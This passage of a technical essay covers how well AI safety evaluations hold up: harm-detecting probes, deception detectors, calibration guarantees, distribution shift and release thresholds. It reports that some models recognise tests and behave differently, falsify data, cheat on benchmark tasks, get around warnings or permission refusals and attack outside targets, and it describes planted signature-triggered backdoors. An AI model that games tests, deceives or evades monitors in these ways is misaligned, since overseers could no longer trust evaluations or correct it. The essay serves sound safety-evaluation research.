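| Linear probe, average over tokens | 1.05% | 0.5% | 13.69% | 99.13% | 63.32% |
| Attention probe, which learns how much each token should count | 0.3% | 0.0% | 9.98% | 87.88% | 35.91% |
| Probe using the highest-scoring window of ten tokens | 0.7% | 1.23% | 8.58% | 3.03% | 26.25% |
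| Gemini 2.5 Flash as judge | 0.3% | 0.7% | 8.58% | 6.06% | 13.51% |

Averaging hid almost every attack in long prompts, and the window largely fixed this. Other probes raised too many false alarms. One missed no long attacks but flagged 82% of long harmless prompts. Training the attention probe on long prompts also worked, reducing the share of long attacks it missed to 1.34%, but training then took 22 times the resources.

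The false-positive rate also depends on which harmless traffic the developer measures. The window probe flagged 0.7% of ordinary short prompts, but 6.71% of harmless questions about cybersecurity. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) reports a similar pattern for a linear probe on Claude Sonnet 4. With a cut-off that refused 0.1% of ordinary conversations, the probe resisted attacks almost as well as a separate classifier built on Claude Haiku 4.5, but it flagged more harmless scientific requests.

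A false-alarm rate of 0.7% would produce 7,000 false alarms per million ordinary prompts. Kramár and colleagues reduce errors with a cascade, in which the probe clears low-scoring prompts, flags high-scoring ones and sends the rest to a language model. Sending about 8% of prompts to Gemini 2.5 Flash gave a lower weighted error than using the probe or Gemini alone, although the error bars were wide. The work informed probes that Google now uses in Gemini. They are still weak against determined attackers, since the window probe missed 42% of attacks that another model had rewritten as stories.

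### Knowing when a model is deceiving

Experts can usually label a cyber attack by reading the prompt, but labelling deception also requires knowing what a model believes and intends. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, define strategic deception as systematically trying to cause a false belief in someone else to achieve some outcome. They argue that researchers don't yet have enough examples they can label confidently. Chughtai also co-wrote the 2025 probe paper.

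One difficulty is telling whether a model misleads a user strategically or by reflex. For example, a developer could fine-tune a model to answer wrongly whenever the user is called Alice. This model would mislead Alice, but it might only be producing a trained response to her name. To find out, a researcher would have to change what Alice seems to know or want and see whether the model's behaviour adapts.

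Role-play causes similar confusion. One MASK prompt casts the model as a secret service agent hiding a security breach from the president. Gemini 2.5 Pro lied as the scenario required, but it also described the agent's posture and facial expression, as if writing fiction, and writing a fictional character's lies isn't deception. The insider-trading test also gives the model a character to play, so a detector's high score on that test may not carry over to a model that deceives for its own reasons.

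A prompt can also change what the model believes. When Smith and colleagues told Gemini that it was Qwen, a different company's model, it continued to say so even when questioned. A researcher who assumes that Gemini still believes it is Gemini would label these answers as lies, although they may be honest mistakes.

If examples are labeled according to the model's instructions or role, a probe can score well by detecting those instead of deception. In Kumar's main dataset, the model gave the correct answer in 29% to 41% of the cases where it was instructed to lie. The probes separated these correct answers from the honest examples as well as they separated real lies, with AUROCs of at least 0.998. They were detecting the instruction to deceive, or perhaps an intention to follow it, whether or not the model said anything false.

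Natarajan and colleagues found that their standard probe often flagged harmless fiction. It also marked a truthful answer about the 737 MAX as deceptive when the model was playing a Boeing spokesperson instructed to protect the company's reputation. One possible reason is that the probe responds to the conflict between the answer and the role.

### Better labels and more specific probes

Smith and colleagues consider several ways around the labelling problem. Researchers could look for statements that a model knows to be false, without asking why it makes them. Such statements are easier to produce than strategic deception, but identifying them still requires knowing what the model believes in that context. Researchers could also take labels from the model's written reasoning, which sometimes contains a plan to deceive. These labels are fairly clear, but they miss deception that the model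 doesn't write down, and a probe trained on them might detect only talk of deception.

Researchers can fine-tune a model to hold a chosen belief and hide it, but they then have to check that the model really holds it. Smith and colleagues also suggest studying agents, whose actions can contradict what they say. An agent's actions are better evidence of what it believes than a second statement, but real cases have more possible explanations.

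Leaving out ambiguous cases makes the labels cleaner but the test easier. *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection* (2026) used GPT-4o to label answers as honest, ambiguous or deceptive, then removed the ambiguous ones. A detector in use would have to score those too.

Natarajan and colleagues recommend choosing the kind of deception first, then training a probe to detect it. They trained 2,000 probes with different settings, and the instructions used in training explained 70.6% of the variation in performance. Picking the best specialised probe for each test set raised the average AUROC from 0.689 to 0.797. This increase overstates the benefit, because they used the test results to choose the probes. On artificial test sets where they knew the type of deception in advance, the matching probe beat the standard one in 12 of 16 cases.

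Even a score of 0.797 is low for rare events. Testers can at least measure whether a probe relies on a role by comparing its scores on honest and lying answers from the same character on the same subject.

A probe's score should also be compared with scores that are easier to obtain. *Telling FIBS* (2026) uses the model's reply when asked, for example, whether it answered truthfully. *Detection Without Correction* (2026) studied false statements that models make by mistake. At every model size above 410 million parameters, the model's confidence in its output did about as well as a probe, or better.

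According to AISI, researchers do not yet know whether they can separate a model's intent to deceive from its representation of what is true, or whether detectors that work on weaker models will work on stronger ones. Training a model against a detector can make the detector's score uninformative, because the model may learn to lower the score without changing its behaviour.

### Choosing a cut-off with a guarantee

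Kramár and colleagues chose their cut-offs by counting a false alarm on ordinary traffic as ten times as bad as a missed attack. A developer who instead wants to limit one kind of error can use the method introduced in *Conformal Risk Control* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2022).

The method needs n labelled calibration cases that played no part in training the detector, and a setting λ that makes the detector more cautious as it increases. Each case has a loss that is never above B and never rises with λ. The developer chooses the smallest λ for which

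[n/(n + 1)] × R(λ) + B/(n + 1) ≤ α,

where R(λ) is the average loss on the calibration cases and α is the permitted loss. The expected loss on the next case is then at most α. The term B/(n + 1) allows for the worst possible loss on that case.

Suppose the loss is 1 for a missed harmful case and 0 for a detected one, so B = 1 and being more cautious means lowering the cut-off. The condition becomes

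(number of misses + 1)/(n + 1) ≤ α.

With 99 harmful calibration cases and α = 5%, the detector may miss four of them, so the developer sets the cut-off at the fifth-lowest score and flags anything at or above it. If the next harmful case comes from the same source, its score is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined ranking. The detector misses the case only if its score is among the lowest five, which has a probability of 5%.

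To limit false alarms instead, the developer calibrates on harmless cases and raises the cut-off. A limit of 0.01% requires at least 9,999 harmless cases, none of which raise an alarm. One cut-off may not meet both limits, because lowering it to miss less harm increases false alarms. A cascade can use two cut-offs, clearing cases below the lower one, flagging cases above the higher one, and sending the rest for review.

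The 5% is an average over possible calibration sets. In the example with 99 cases, about one set in six would give a cut-off that misses more than 7% of later harmful cases. Larger sets reduce this variation. Angelopoulos and colleagues tested the method on images of growths in the gut. They used 1,000 calibration images and set a limit of 10% on the average share of each growth that the detector could miss. Over 1,000 random splits of the data, the average share missed was 9.87%, with a standard deviation of 1.14 percentage points.

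The guarantee requires the calibration cases and the next case to be exchangeable, which *NL2RCtrl* (2026) defines as having the same joint distribution in any order. Newer versions keep this requirement. *A uniform improvement to conformal risk control via a generalization of e-closure* (2026) uses slack in the original rule, and *Conformal Risk Training* (2025) extends the method to the average of the worst losses.

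Angelopoulos and colleagues also bound the expected loss when the data change. The limit rises by B times the sum, over all calibration cases, of the total variation distance between that case's distribution and the new case's. This distance is the largest difference between the two distributions' probabilities for the same event. If it is only 0.01 for each of the 99 cases, the 5% limit rises to 104%, which guarantees nothing.

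If the developer knows how much more common each kind of input has become, a weighted version of the rule restores the guarantee, as long as the same input would still receive the same label. In the example, if the next case is of a kind five times as common as before and the other weights are all 1, the detector must catch all 99 cases. Weighting can't help with a kind of input that the calibration data could never have contained.

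Developers can draw harmless calibration cases from recent traffic, so a limit on false alarms will plausibly hold while traffic stays similar. Harmful cases more often come from staged tests, where a model that recognizes it is being tested may behave differently. Attackers also break exchangeability on purpose by resending prompts they find the detector misses. A detector calibrated to miss 5% of staged attacks could therefore miss nearly all real ones.

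## When test results do not carry over to deployment

Any measure computed from tests describes performance on those tests, just as a detector's calibration on staged attacks describes its performance on those attacks. Using the measure to predict performance in deployment requires an assumption about whether the requests, the model's behaviour and the scoring rule stay the same.

### Changed inputs

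Let Q be the distribution of test prompts and P the distribution of requests in deployment, with harm rates p_Q and p_P. Kaur gives a short argument that a clean result on Q places no limit on p_P:

1. Suppose a set of requests, A, makes up a share δ of Q and 1 − δ of P, and the model answers harmfully on A and nowhere else.
2. Then p_Q = δ, and n independent test prompts all pass with probability (1 − δ)ⁿ, which approaches 1 as δ shrinks.
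3. But p_P = 1 − δ, which also approaches 1.

With δ = 10⁻⁶, the model passes a 520-prompt test 99.95% of the time and gives harmful answers to almost every request in deployment. Real traffic will rarely differ this much from a test, but the developer can't tell from the test result whether it does.

One assumption that repairs the argument is that no input is more than W times as common in deployment as in the test. In that case P(x) ≤ W × Q(x) for every input x, and

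p_P = Σ P(x)p(x) ≤ W × Σ Q(x)p(x) = W × p_Q,

where p(x) is the probability of a harmful answer to x. Three million clean trials limit p_Q to one in a million with 95% confidence. If W is 20, they limit p_P to one in 50,000, which allows 20,000 harmful answers in a billion requests. Getting back to one in a million would take 60 million trials. For a clean test of 520 prompts, the limit on p_P reaches 100% when W is about 174.

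If the test omits some kind of request altogether, W is infinite. The developer can then treat those requests separately. If they make up a share η of deployment, they add at most η to the harm rate, so

p_P ≤ W × p_Q + η,

where W now covers only the other requests. If η is one in 10,000, the last term alone allows 100,000 harmful answers in a billion requests, and further testing on Q does nothing to reduce it.

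Nobody can estimate W for individual prompts, because most exact wordings appear only once. A developer can instead estimate it for broader categories, such as topics or languages. In the earlier example, the ratio was 50 for the topic of a drug in the news. But this approach also assumes that the model fails equally often on test prompts and real requests within each category. That assumption can be badly wrong, because rewording a request can change its risk enormously, as Angell and colleagues found.

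Kaur compared two public benchmarks, AdvBench and HarmBench, with 9,089 real user queries from a collection of chatbot conversations. The benchmark prompts were more similar to each other than to the user queries. Measured by word frequencies, average similarity was 0.18 among benchmark prompts and 0.057 between benchmark prompts and user queries. Measured with a neural network that represents the meaning of a sentence, the averages were 0.19 and 0.055.

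These figures are evidence that the benchmarks don't resemble ordinary use, but they don't provide an estimate of W. Two sets of prompts can be similar on average even if one lacks a dangerous kind of request. The queries also came from ordinary users, and Kaur notes that the benchmarks could still resemble real attacks, as their designers intended. Checking this would take a large public collection of real attacks, and Kaur knows of none.

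Tests can also be much shorter than real use. After incidents with a model that works on long tasks, OpenAI paused its internal deployment and rebuilt its safety system. The company recommends that tests match the mix and length of real runs.

### Changed behaviour

A model with evaluation awareness may behave differently when it recognises a test. It can recognise a test only from cues in its input, such as an implausible reply from a simulated tool. If every test prompt contains such cues, the test includes no ordinary requests, and the bound above no longer helps.

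Suppose a model recognises some share, a, of test trials as tests and never fails on those. If the other trials are typical of deployment, n trials provide only as much information as n × (1 − a) trials that the model doesn't recognise. The developer therefore needs twice as many trials at a = 50%, and 100 times as many at a = 99%. Even more information is lost if the model mainly recognises the trials on which it would otherwise have failed.

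Researchers often estimate how frequently a model recognises tests by searching its written reasoning for remarks about being in a test. In September 2025, Apollo Research and OpenAI published such measurements for part of the training of OpenAI's reasoning model o3. The share of alignment-test samples in which the model recognised an alignment test rose from 2% to 20.6%. OpenAI explained in March 2026 that this stage of training aimed to improve capabilities, came before any safety training and included no alignment tests. On capability tests, the model never wrote that it was in an alignment test.

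OpenAI also measured a broader behaviour, metagaming, in which a model reasons about how someone will grade, reward or monitor it. Metagaming increased on both alignment and capability tests. In one version of a scenario, the developers told the model that it was being evaluated and that a high score would block its deployment. Various signs of evaluation awareness increased during training in this version, but not in one where a low score would block deployment.

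The model may notice things that it leaves out of its written reasoning. In a test of whether o3 would falsify logs, metagaming fell from 54.9% to 2.7% between the end of this training stage and release, and misconduct fell from 95.2% to 0.7%. OpenAI could not yet tell whether the model had learned to behave well for good reasons or had stopped writing down its metagaming. In the test where a high score blocks deployment, metagaming rose from 23.5% to 54.5% and misconduct rose from 1.7% to 10.8%.

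More recent models mention tests more often. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that Apollo Research found evaluation awareness in 41.1% of Astra's samples at one high level of reasoning effort, compared with 27.7% for GPT-5.5 at the same level. Astra's rate rose to 50.6% at the maximum level. In one of Apollo's tests, Astra falsified data labels in 17 of 10,000 runs, while GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 36 of 100. If the runs were independent, the 95% upper bound on Astra's falsification rate in that test would be about 0.25%. Yet Apollo did not consider the low rates of misbehaviour substantial evidence of alignment, because of Astra's awareness and the short testing period. Sampling adds little uncertainty here compared with the assumption that behaviour in tests carries over to deployment.

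OpenAI also simulated Astra's deployment by replaying 54,218 internal coding tasks. Astra's reasoning showed evaluation awareness in 9.6% of them, compared with 2.8% for Sol and 0.76% in the original traffic, which came from several models. A monitor flagged severe misbehaviour 73 times for Sol and 34 times for Astra, a fall of 53%. Among the tasks where neither model mentioned a test, the fall was about 57%. Awareness that the models wrote down therefore doesn't explain the improvement, though unwritten awareness could.

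For a more direct check, OpenAI gave a judge model pairs of simulated and original runs and asked it to pick the real one. The judge picked Astra's simulated run 42.6% of the time, close to the 50% expected from guessing. This check doesn't depend on what Astra writes, but Astra might detect cues that the judge misses.

Anthropic examines a model's internal workings for awareness of being tested that the model does not put in writing. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that 43% of audit transcripts for Claude Mythos 5.2 scored at least 6 out of 10, meaning that this awareness appeared to shape a specific choice, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models. These percentages are not comparable with OpenAI's, which come from written reasoning. cheema criticises Anthropic for offering little or no estimate of how much the awareness changed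 behaviour, or in which direction.

*Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) uses a small experiment to attempt such an estimate for the related model Fable 5.2. The model took a forbidden shortcut in 34% of runs in one test environment, but in only 7% when the prompt began with a line saying that the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. The same line made little difference for the previous version, Fable 5.1 (57% without it and 53% with it). If Fable 5.2 recognised every test without being told, and reacted as it did to that line, testing would understate this behaviour by a factor of about five. peralice calls the work very tentative.

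Awareness of being tested can also make a model look worse than it is. Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026) describes a study by Joy Hsu and Sam Arnesen, which OpenAI cites in *How we measure alignment* (2026). The study compared how often six models respected warnings in a test and in roughly similar real coding work. All six respected warnings less often in the test, by 10.2 to 37.4 percentage points, even though they mentioned being in a test in 57.0% to 83.7% of test runs and only 4.6% to 23.5% of real ones.

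The result depended on what the models thought the test measured. They respected the warning in 61.3% of runs where they guessed the test's purpose correctly, but in only 22.8% of runs where they thought it measured resistance to malicious instructions. The study covered only six models and used approximate matching, so it can't establish a general pattern, but it is a good reason not to assume that tests always overstate how well a model will behave in deployment.

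The UK's AI Security Institute tested Astra on simulated hacking exercises. When the instructions didn't say whether internet access was allowed, Astra attacked outside targets in 60 of 499 runs. It often considered that the environment might be a simulation. If it attacks only when it correctly recognises a simulation, the result is much weaker evidence of how it would behave in real exercises.

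Measurements of test awareness have their own errors. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i et al., 2026) studied how well models distinguish test transcripts from deployment transcripts. The choice of model that generated the deployment transcripts accounted for 11.25% of the variance in the measurements and could change which models ranked as most aware. A question that detected awareness well in one model could do little better than chance on another, so a model may score low only because the question did not suit it.

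If one model recognises several different tests, their results may share the same error, which limits how much evidence they provide together.

### When the model can choose which cases fail

Even a correct guarantee about average performance can be weak. UK AISI is studying ways to train honest systems that provably succeed in a fraction 1 − ε of cases, where ε is small. Standard learning theory treats the remaining failures as randomly distributed across requests. The institute warns that in the worst case for safety, a model is advanced enough to choose strategically where it fails.

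Suppose ε is one in a million, so the guarantee allows 1,000 failures in a billion requests. If one request in 100,000 could lead to a catastrophe, 10,000 of the billion could. Random failures would fall on an average of 0.01 of these dangerous requests. If the model failed selectively, all 1,000 failures could fall on them, 100,000 times as many, without the failure rate exceeding ε.

A bound from clean tests has the same weakness, since it also limits only the number of failures. One possible defence is to combine many outputs so that no single answer decides anything, but that would do little good if the model failed in the same way each time. AISI's list of open problems includes restricting what a system can do in the remaining ε cases.

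### Changed scoring

A test result can also change when the model and the test stay the same. In June 2026, METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, measured the time horizon of GPT-5.6 Sol (METR, 2026). A model's 50% time horizon is the time a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. METR calls it cheating when a model exploits bugs in the test environment or uses a strategy that the task forbids. In one task, for example, Sol extracted hidden source code that contained details of the expected answer.

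METR found more cheating than for any public model it had evaluated with the same setup. The estimate depended on how METR counted those attempts:

| Treatment of cheating attempts | 50% time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---:|---:|
| Count as failures (METR's standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | over 270 hours | not given |

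The intervals account for the uncertainty from limited data under a given counting rule, but not for the choice of rule. The standard method's interval has an upper limit of 40 hours, which is below both of the other estimates.

The best way to score attempts to cheat depends on what is being measured. If METR wants to know which tasks Sol could complete honestly, counting every such attempt as a failure may give too low a figure, because the model might have solved some of those tasks without cheating. Counting them all as successes may give too high a figure. Discarding them left no data for several of the long tasks that would have been most informative. METR considers none of the three figures robust. It relied on other benchmarks and the long-term trend to judge that Sol was not far ahead of other leading models.

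A developer measuring a harm rate faces the same problem with borderline answers. It can calculate the rate under each reasonable rule for counting them to see whether the release decision depends on the rule. If it does, the developer needs to settle the rule before seeing the results, or it could choose the one that permits release.

### Selection and Goodhart's law

Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, says that a measure becomes less reliable once people use it as a target. One reason is luck. Suppose a developer trains twenty versions of a model, each with a true harm rate of 0.5%, and plans to release one that passes 500 independent tests without a failure. A single version passes with probability

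0.995⁵⁰⁰ = 8.2%.

If the versions pass or fail independently, the chance that at least one passes is

1 − (1 − 0.082)²⁰ = 82%.

The version that passes is just as harmful as the others.

Selection also undermines the confidence bound. A clean result on 500 tests gives a 95% upper bound of 0.6% on the failure rate. If every version's true failure rate equals that bound, each has a 5% chance of passing, but there is a 64% chance that at least one of the twenty passes. A developer who keeps count of the versions can correct for this by allowing each only a 0.25% chance of passing, which raises the bound to 1.2%. The developer can also test the selected version on 500 fresh prompts. In the first example, it would pass again only 8.2% of the time.

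Counting versions doesn't correct for training that teaches a model to pass a particular test. Kaur distinguishes avoiding a harm from refusing particular wordings of a request. A model that has learned only to refuse certain wordings may comply when an attacker rephrases the request in the past tense or another language. Kaur recommends reporting the difference in attack success between known and new kinds of attack, and having independent bodies keep test sets private.

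OpenAI built two of Astra's alignment tests after training had finished. In one, the model met a warning or a barrier, which Astra tried to get around in 19% of runs and Sol in 64%. In the other, a second model had refused permission for an action, and Astra tried to get around the refusal in none of its runs and Sol in 5%. Astra could not have learned these particular tests during training, so the results are better evidence of a general improvement than a score on an old benchmark. However, Astra may still have recognised them as tests.

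A measure can remain useful even when developers use it as a target. OpenAI turned failures of its long-running model into new tests, and found that improving on those tests also led to safer behaviour in production. But its work on metagaming points to a risk that developers who keep training away the failures they catch will favour models that misbehave only when nobody is likely to notice. METR similarly says it could become more concerned if future models showed far fewer faults than Sol, because they might have learned to evade detection.

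### Hidden triggers

Someone can also plant a fault that testing will not find, as Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues proved in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022). A backdoor is a behaviour that appears only when the input contains a secret trigger. Their general method uses a digital signature, a code that only the holder of a secret key can produce but that anyone can check. The altered model checks each input for a valid signature. If it finds one, the backdoor activates. Otherwise, the model gives the same output as the original.

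A tester would have to forge a signature to find an input on which the two models differ. If a random string has a 2⁻¹²⁸ chance of being valid, a billion random tests have about a 3 × 10⁻³⁰ chance of triggering the backdoor. Splitting methods fail here for the same reason they fail on an exact password.

The proof assumes that secure digital signatures exist, which most cryptographers believe but nobody has proved. It also assumes that the tester can run the model but not inspect its weights, where the signature check might be visible. For certain simple networks with random first-layer weights, Goldwasser and colleagues proved that even a tester with the weights and the training data can't efficiently tell whether the network has a backdoor. This second result assumes that certain mathematical problems are as hard as researchers believe, and it does not cover language models trained in the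 usual way.

These theorems show that a malicious trainer could build such backdoors, but they don't imply that ordinary training produces them. Training adjusts weights to improve results on the training data. If no valid signature appears in that data, checking for one doesn't improve results, so there is no evident reason why training would create the check. Ordinary users would almost never activate such a backdoor by accident, for the same reason that testers can't find it. In the running case, the backdoor would add almost nothing to the number of harmful answers unless someone with the key used it.

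The developer's main protection against this kind of backdoor is therefore to control who can alter the training code and weights. A model could still learn a simpler trigger from its data, such as a particular phrase or date. The theorems give no reason to think such a trigger would be impossible to find, but a clean test doesn't rule one out.

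## Setting a threshold from costs, prior belief and combined evidence

Passing a test doesn't rule out every fault, but a developer can still justify releasing a model if the remaining risk is small compared with what would be lost by holding it back. How much evidence that takes depends on the harm an unsafe model could do, the loss from withholding a safe one, and how likely the model seemed to be unsafe before testing.

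### The decision rule

Let C_u be the cost of deploying an unsafe model and C_a the cost of needlessly holding back an acceptable one. Deploying is at least as good as holding back when its expected cost is no higher:

P(unsafe | result) × C_u ≤ P(acceptable | result) × C_a.

Rearranging, the odds that the model is unsafe, given the result, must be at most C_a/C_u. This is 1/L, where L is the loss ratio. Those odds are the prior odds times the likelihood ratio, O₀ × Λ, so the developer should deploy when

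Λ ≤ τ = 1/(L × O₀).

Kaur uses this rule to turn a tolerance for risk into a number of tests. If deploying an unsafe model is 100 times as bad as a needless delay, and the prior odds are even, τ is 0.01. If the acceptable model has half the unsafe model's harm rate, meeting this threshold takes 915 clean tests when the unsafe model's rate is 1 in 100, 9,204 when it is 1 in 1,000 and 92,097 when it is 1 in 10,000. The table applies the same formula to other priors, with L still at 100.

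| Prior chance that the model is unsafe | τ | Clean tests, 1 in 100 | Clean tests, 1 in 1,000 | Clean tests, 1 in 10,000 |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 1% | 0.99 | 2 | 21 | 201 |
| 20% | 0.04 | 639 | 6,433 | 64,373 |
| 50% | 0.01 | 915 | 9,204 | 92,097 |
| 90% | 0.0011 | 1,351 | 13,595 | 136,038 |

Varying the prior probability that a model is unsafe between 20% and 90% changes the number of tests needed by only a factor of about two. The prior matters much more near 1%, because a developer who puts it below 1 in 101 may release the model without testing it. A prior that low therefore needs its own evidence, such as how many earlier models built the same way turned out to be unsafe.

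Acceptable models also rarely pass at these sample sizes. In 9,204 tests, a model with a harm rate of 0.0005 fails 4.6 times on average and has only a 1% chance of never failing. A developer can avoid this problem by running more tests and allowing some failures. At an unsafe rate of 1 in 1,000, each failure roughly doubles Λ, and it takes about 1,386 more clean tests to cancel that increase. With 40,000 tests, Λ stays below 0.01 for up to 22 failures. An acceptable model has a 72% chance of staying within that limit, and an unsafe one has a 0.14% chance.

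### Multiplying likelihood ratios

The likelihood ratios of two measures multiply if the measures are independent, meaning that passing one makes passing the other no more likely among unsafe models, and likewise among acceptable models. The sharp red-team campaign described earlier has a ratio of 0.11 when it finds nothing, and 520 clean prompts have a ratio of 0.77, so together they give 0.086. Two such campaigns give 0.012 and three give 0.0014, so three would meet a threshold of 0.01.

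Multiplying goes badly wrong when one hidden fact affects every result. Suppose there is a 30% chance that an unsafe model recognises tests, in which case it passes all of them. Otherwise it passes each test with probability 0.05. An acceptable model always passes. After n clean tests, the likelihood ratio is

Λ = 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.05ⁿ.

| Clean tests | Correct Λ | Λ from multiplying |
|---:|---:|---:|
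| 1 | 0.335 | 0.335 |
| 2 | 0.302 | 0.112 |
| 3 | 0.300 | 0.038 |
| 5 | 0.300 | 0.004 |

No number of these tests takes Λ below 0.3, so from even prior odds the chance that the model is unsafe never falls below 23%. This floor exists because the model recognises either all of the tests or none. If it recognised only a random share, running more tests would compensate for the ones it recognised. Multiplying the tests' likelihood ratios misses the floor and makes five tests look more than sufficient for τ = 0.01.

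Kaur's general explanation for the floor is that if the model adopts a single policy once it infers that it is being tested, the test results depend on its safety only through that policy. However many tests the developer adds, the total evidence about safety can't exceed what the policy itself would provide. In the example, the first test provides 1.58 bits and all later ones together add only 0.16.

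A different kind of measure can get below the floor. If a probe misses only 10% of unsafe models that recognise tests, and never flags an acceptable one, a clean result multiplies the 0.3 by 0.1, giving about 0.03. To measure that 10%, the developer needs positive controls that also recognise tests.

### When more agreement means less

Unanimous results can weaken a case. *Too good to be true* (Gunn, Chapeau-Blondeau and colleagues, 2016) analyses a police line-up in which a witness picks out a guilty suspect 52% of the time and an innocent one 13% of the time. It assumes that one line-up in 100 is biased, so that each witness picks the suspect 90% of the time, guilty or not. If the chance of guilt starts at 50%, it peaks at about 94% after three unanimous witnesses and falls to 59% after ten, so no number of unanimous witnesses can bring it to 95%. In a fair line-up, about half the witnesses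 would fail to pick even a guilty suspect, so ten identifications out of ten suggest that the line-up was biased.

Safety tests can produce the same pattern. If a judge model wrongly flags 1% of harmless answers, the chance that it flags none of 1,000 answers from a harmless model is about 0.004%. Even if the initial chance that a software fault had stopped the judge from flagging anything was only one in a thousand, a report with no flags would raise it to about 96%, so the report would provide almost no evidence of safety.

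### Correlated evidence in automated research

The problem grows when AI agents produce much of the evidence. *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) considers a plan in which each generation of AI agents does the research used to decide whether the next is safe to deploy. The agents have to estimate the chance that the next agent is scheming, or covertly and strategically pursuing a hidden objective. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues argue that this estimate could be catastrophically wrong even if no individual study is wrong and none of the agents doing the research is scheming.

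In their example, an agent writes ten papers, each with some evidence that its successor is not scheming. Together they look convincing, but all ten may depend on the same theory of how AI agents behave. Suppose, for illustration, that each paper has Λ = 0.5. If the papers are independent, their combined Λ is 0.001. But suppose there is a 10% chance that the theory is wrong, and that if it is, all ten papers would look reassuring even if the successor were scheming. Each paper alone still has Λ = 0.5, but the combined Λ is 0.1, which is 100 times weaker evidence.

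Bowkis and colleagues identify such links among agents, human reviewers and studies. Agents share weights, training data and biases from their training rewards. Reviewers share blind spots, and studies share methods and assumptions. Checking pairs of papers for links isn't enough, because three results can depend on one another even when no two of them do. For example, if two fair coins are tossed and the third result is whether they match, any two of the three results are independent, but together those two determine the third.

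Relying on a few key papers would simplify the problem, but someone has to choose them, and if an agent does, the developer has to trust its judgement. Bowkis and colleagues suggest that Bayesian belief networks could help. In these diagrams, each claim has a table of probabilities that depends on the claims pointing to it. In the example above, "the model recognises tests" would point to every test result. However, a network includes only the links that someone thought to draw. Bowkis and colleagues also argue about what could go wrong without measuring how often it does.

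### When people disagree about the prior

A developer and a regulator may never agree on O₀. Conservative Bayesian inference requires them to agree on only one belief they can defend, such as being 90% confident that the failure rate is at most some engineering goal ε, rather than on a full prior distribution. Of the many priors that fit this belief, the method uses the one that gives the least confidence in the claim.

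For the claim that the rate is at most b, after n tests without failure, Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, find that the worst prior has just two points. It puts all the belief in a good system, θ, at ε, the worst rate that still meets the goal. It puts the rest immediately above b, where clean tests count against it least. The confidence in the claim is then

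θ(1 − ε)ⁿ / [θ(1 − ε)ⁿ + (1 − θ)(1 − b)ⁿ].

So comparing one unsafe rate with one acceptable rate is the worst case if b and ε are chosen this way.

Zhao and colleagues applied the formula to self-driving cars. Human drivers in the United States had about 1.09 fatal events per 100 million miles in 2013. An assessor who starts out 90% confident that a self-driving car is 100 times safer than human drivers needs 69 million miles without a fatality to be 95% confident that it is at least as safe as they are. An assessor who starts out 10% confident needs 476 million. The classical calculation, which uses no prior, gives 275 million. No amount of driving without a fatality can support a bound lower than ε, because the assessor never stated a belief about rates below ε.

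If the system is updated after 69 million clean miles, an assessor who is 99% confident that the new version is no worse needs another 19 million miles with it. An assessor who is only 80% confident needs 170 million, more than the old version needed. The strong belief in the engineering goal applied only to the old version, and the remaining 20% includes the possibility that the old version was almost perfect and the new one isn't. Language models change often, so this matters to developers who want to apply one model's test results to the next.

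One objection to the method, which Salako and Muhammad (2025) stress in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, is that a prior can be conservative for one claim and optimistic for another. A developer who finds the worst prior for "p is below one in a million" can't reuse it for "the next million answers will all be harmless". Salako and Muhammad (2026) also show, in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, that failure counts that don't distinguish between types of failure can lead to dangerously optimistic claims, even when an assessor tries to use them conservatively.

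The formula also assumes independent tests. Salako and Zhao (2022), in *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests*, drop that assumption and let the assessor assign some probability, φ, to failures coming in clusters. Clean tests then raise confidence at first but eventually lower it, because a long clean record is also consistent with an unreliable system whose tests all pass or fail together. If the system may have no faults at all, confidence keeps rising but never exceeds θ/[θ + (1 − b)φ]. With θ = 70%, φ = 10% and a small b, the limit is 87.5%. Nobody expects a large language model to be free of faults, so the less favourable result, in which confidence eventually falls, is the one that applies.

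Another approach avoids priors by fixing an error rate. In the Neyman–Pearson method, the developer considers only tests that release an unsafe model at most, say, 5% of the time, and chooses the one that releases acceptable models most often. If unsafe models cause harm in 1 in 1,000 tests, requiring 2,995 tests without harm meets this limit. But the limit is set without regard to cost, and the share of released models that are unsafe still depends on the share of candidates that are unsafe. Suppose acceptable models have half the harm rate of unsafe ones, so that they pass 22% of the time. If half of all candidates are unsafe, 18% of released models will be unsafe. If only 1% of candidates are unsafe, the figure falls to 0.2%.

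Worst-case rules take costs into account but can make evidence irrelevant. The simplest one chooses the action whose worst outcome is least bad. The worst outcome of deploying is an unsafe model in use, and clean tests can never rule that out, so the developer never deploys. A milder rule accepts the model only if the evidence is sufficient under every prior that someone defends. Conservative Bayesian inference is a special case of this rule, as Salako and Muhammad point out in their 2025 paper. The milder rule's weakness is that the most pessimistic person sets the threshold. With L = 100 and an unsafe rate of 1 in 1,000, adding one assessor who thinks the model is 99% likely to be unsafe raises the requirement from 9,204 clean tests to 18,387.

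Publishing Λ can make some of these disputes unnecessary. Release is justified for anyone whose prior odds are at most 1/(L × Λ). If Λ = 0.02 and L = 100, the limit is a prior chance of about 33%, so two people who put the chance at 5% and 25% would both favor release.

### When another test is worth its cost

A test has value only if some result would change the decision. Suppose an unsafe model fails 1 in 1,000 times, an acceptable one fails half as often, and the prior chance that the model is unsafe is 20%. Holding back an acceptable model costs $10 million, and deploying an unsafe one costs $1 billion. Without a test, the expected cost is $200 million for deploying and $8 million for holding back, so the developer holds back. Knowing for certain whether the model is unsafe would save that $8 million, so no test can be worth more.

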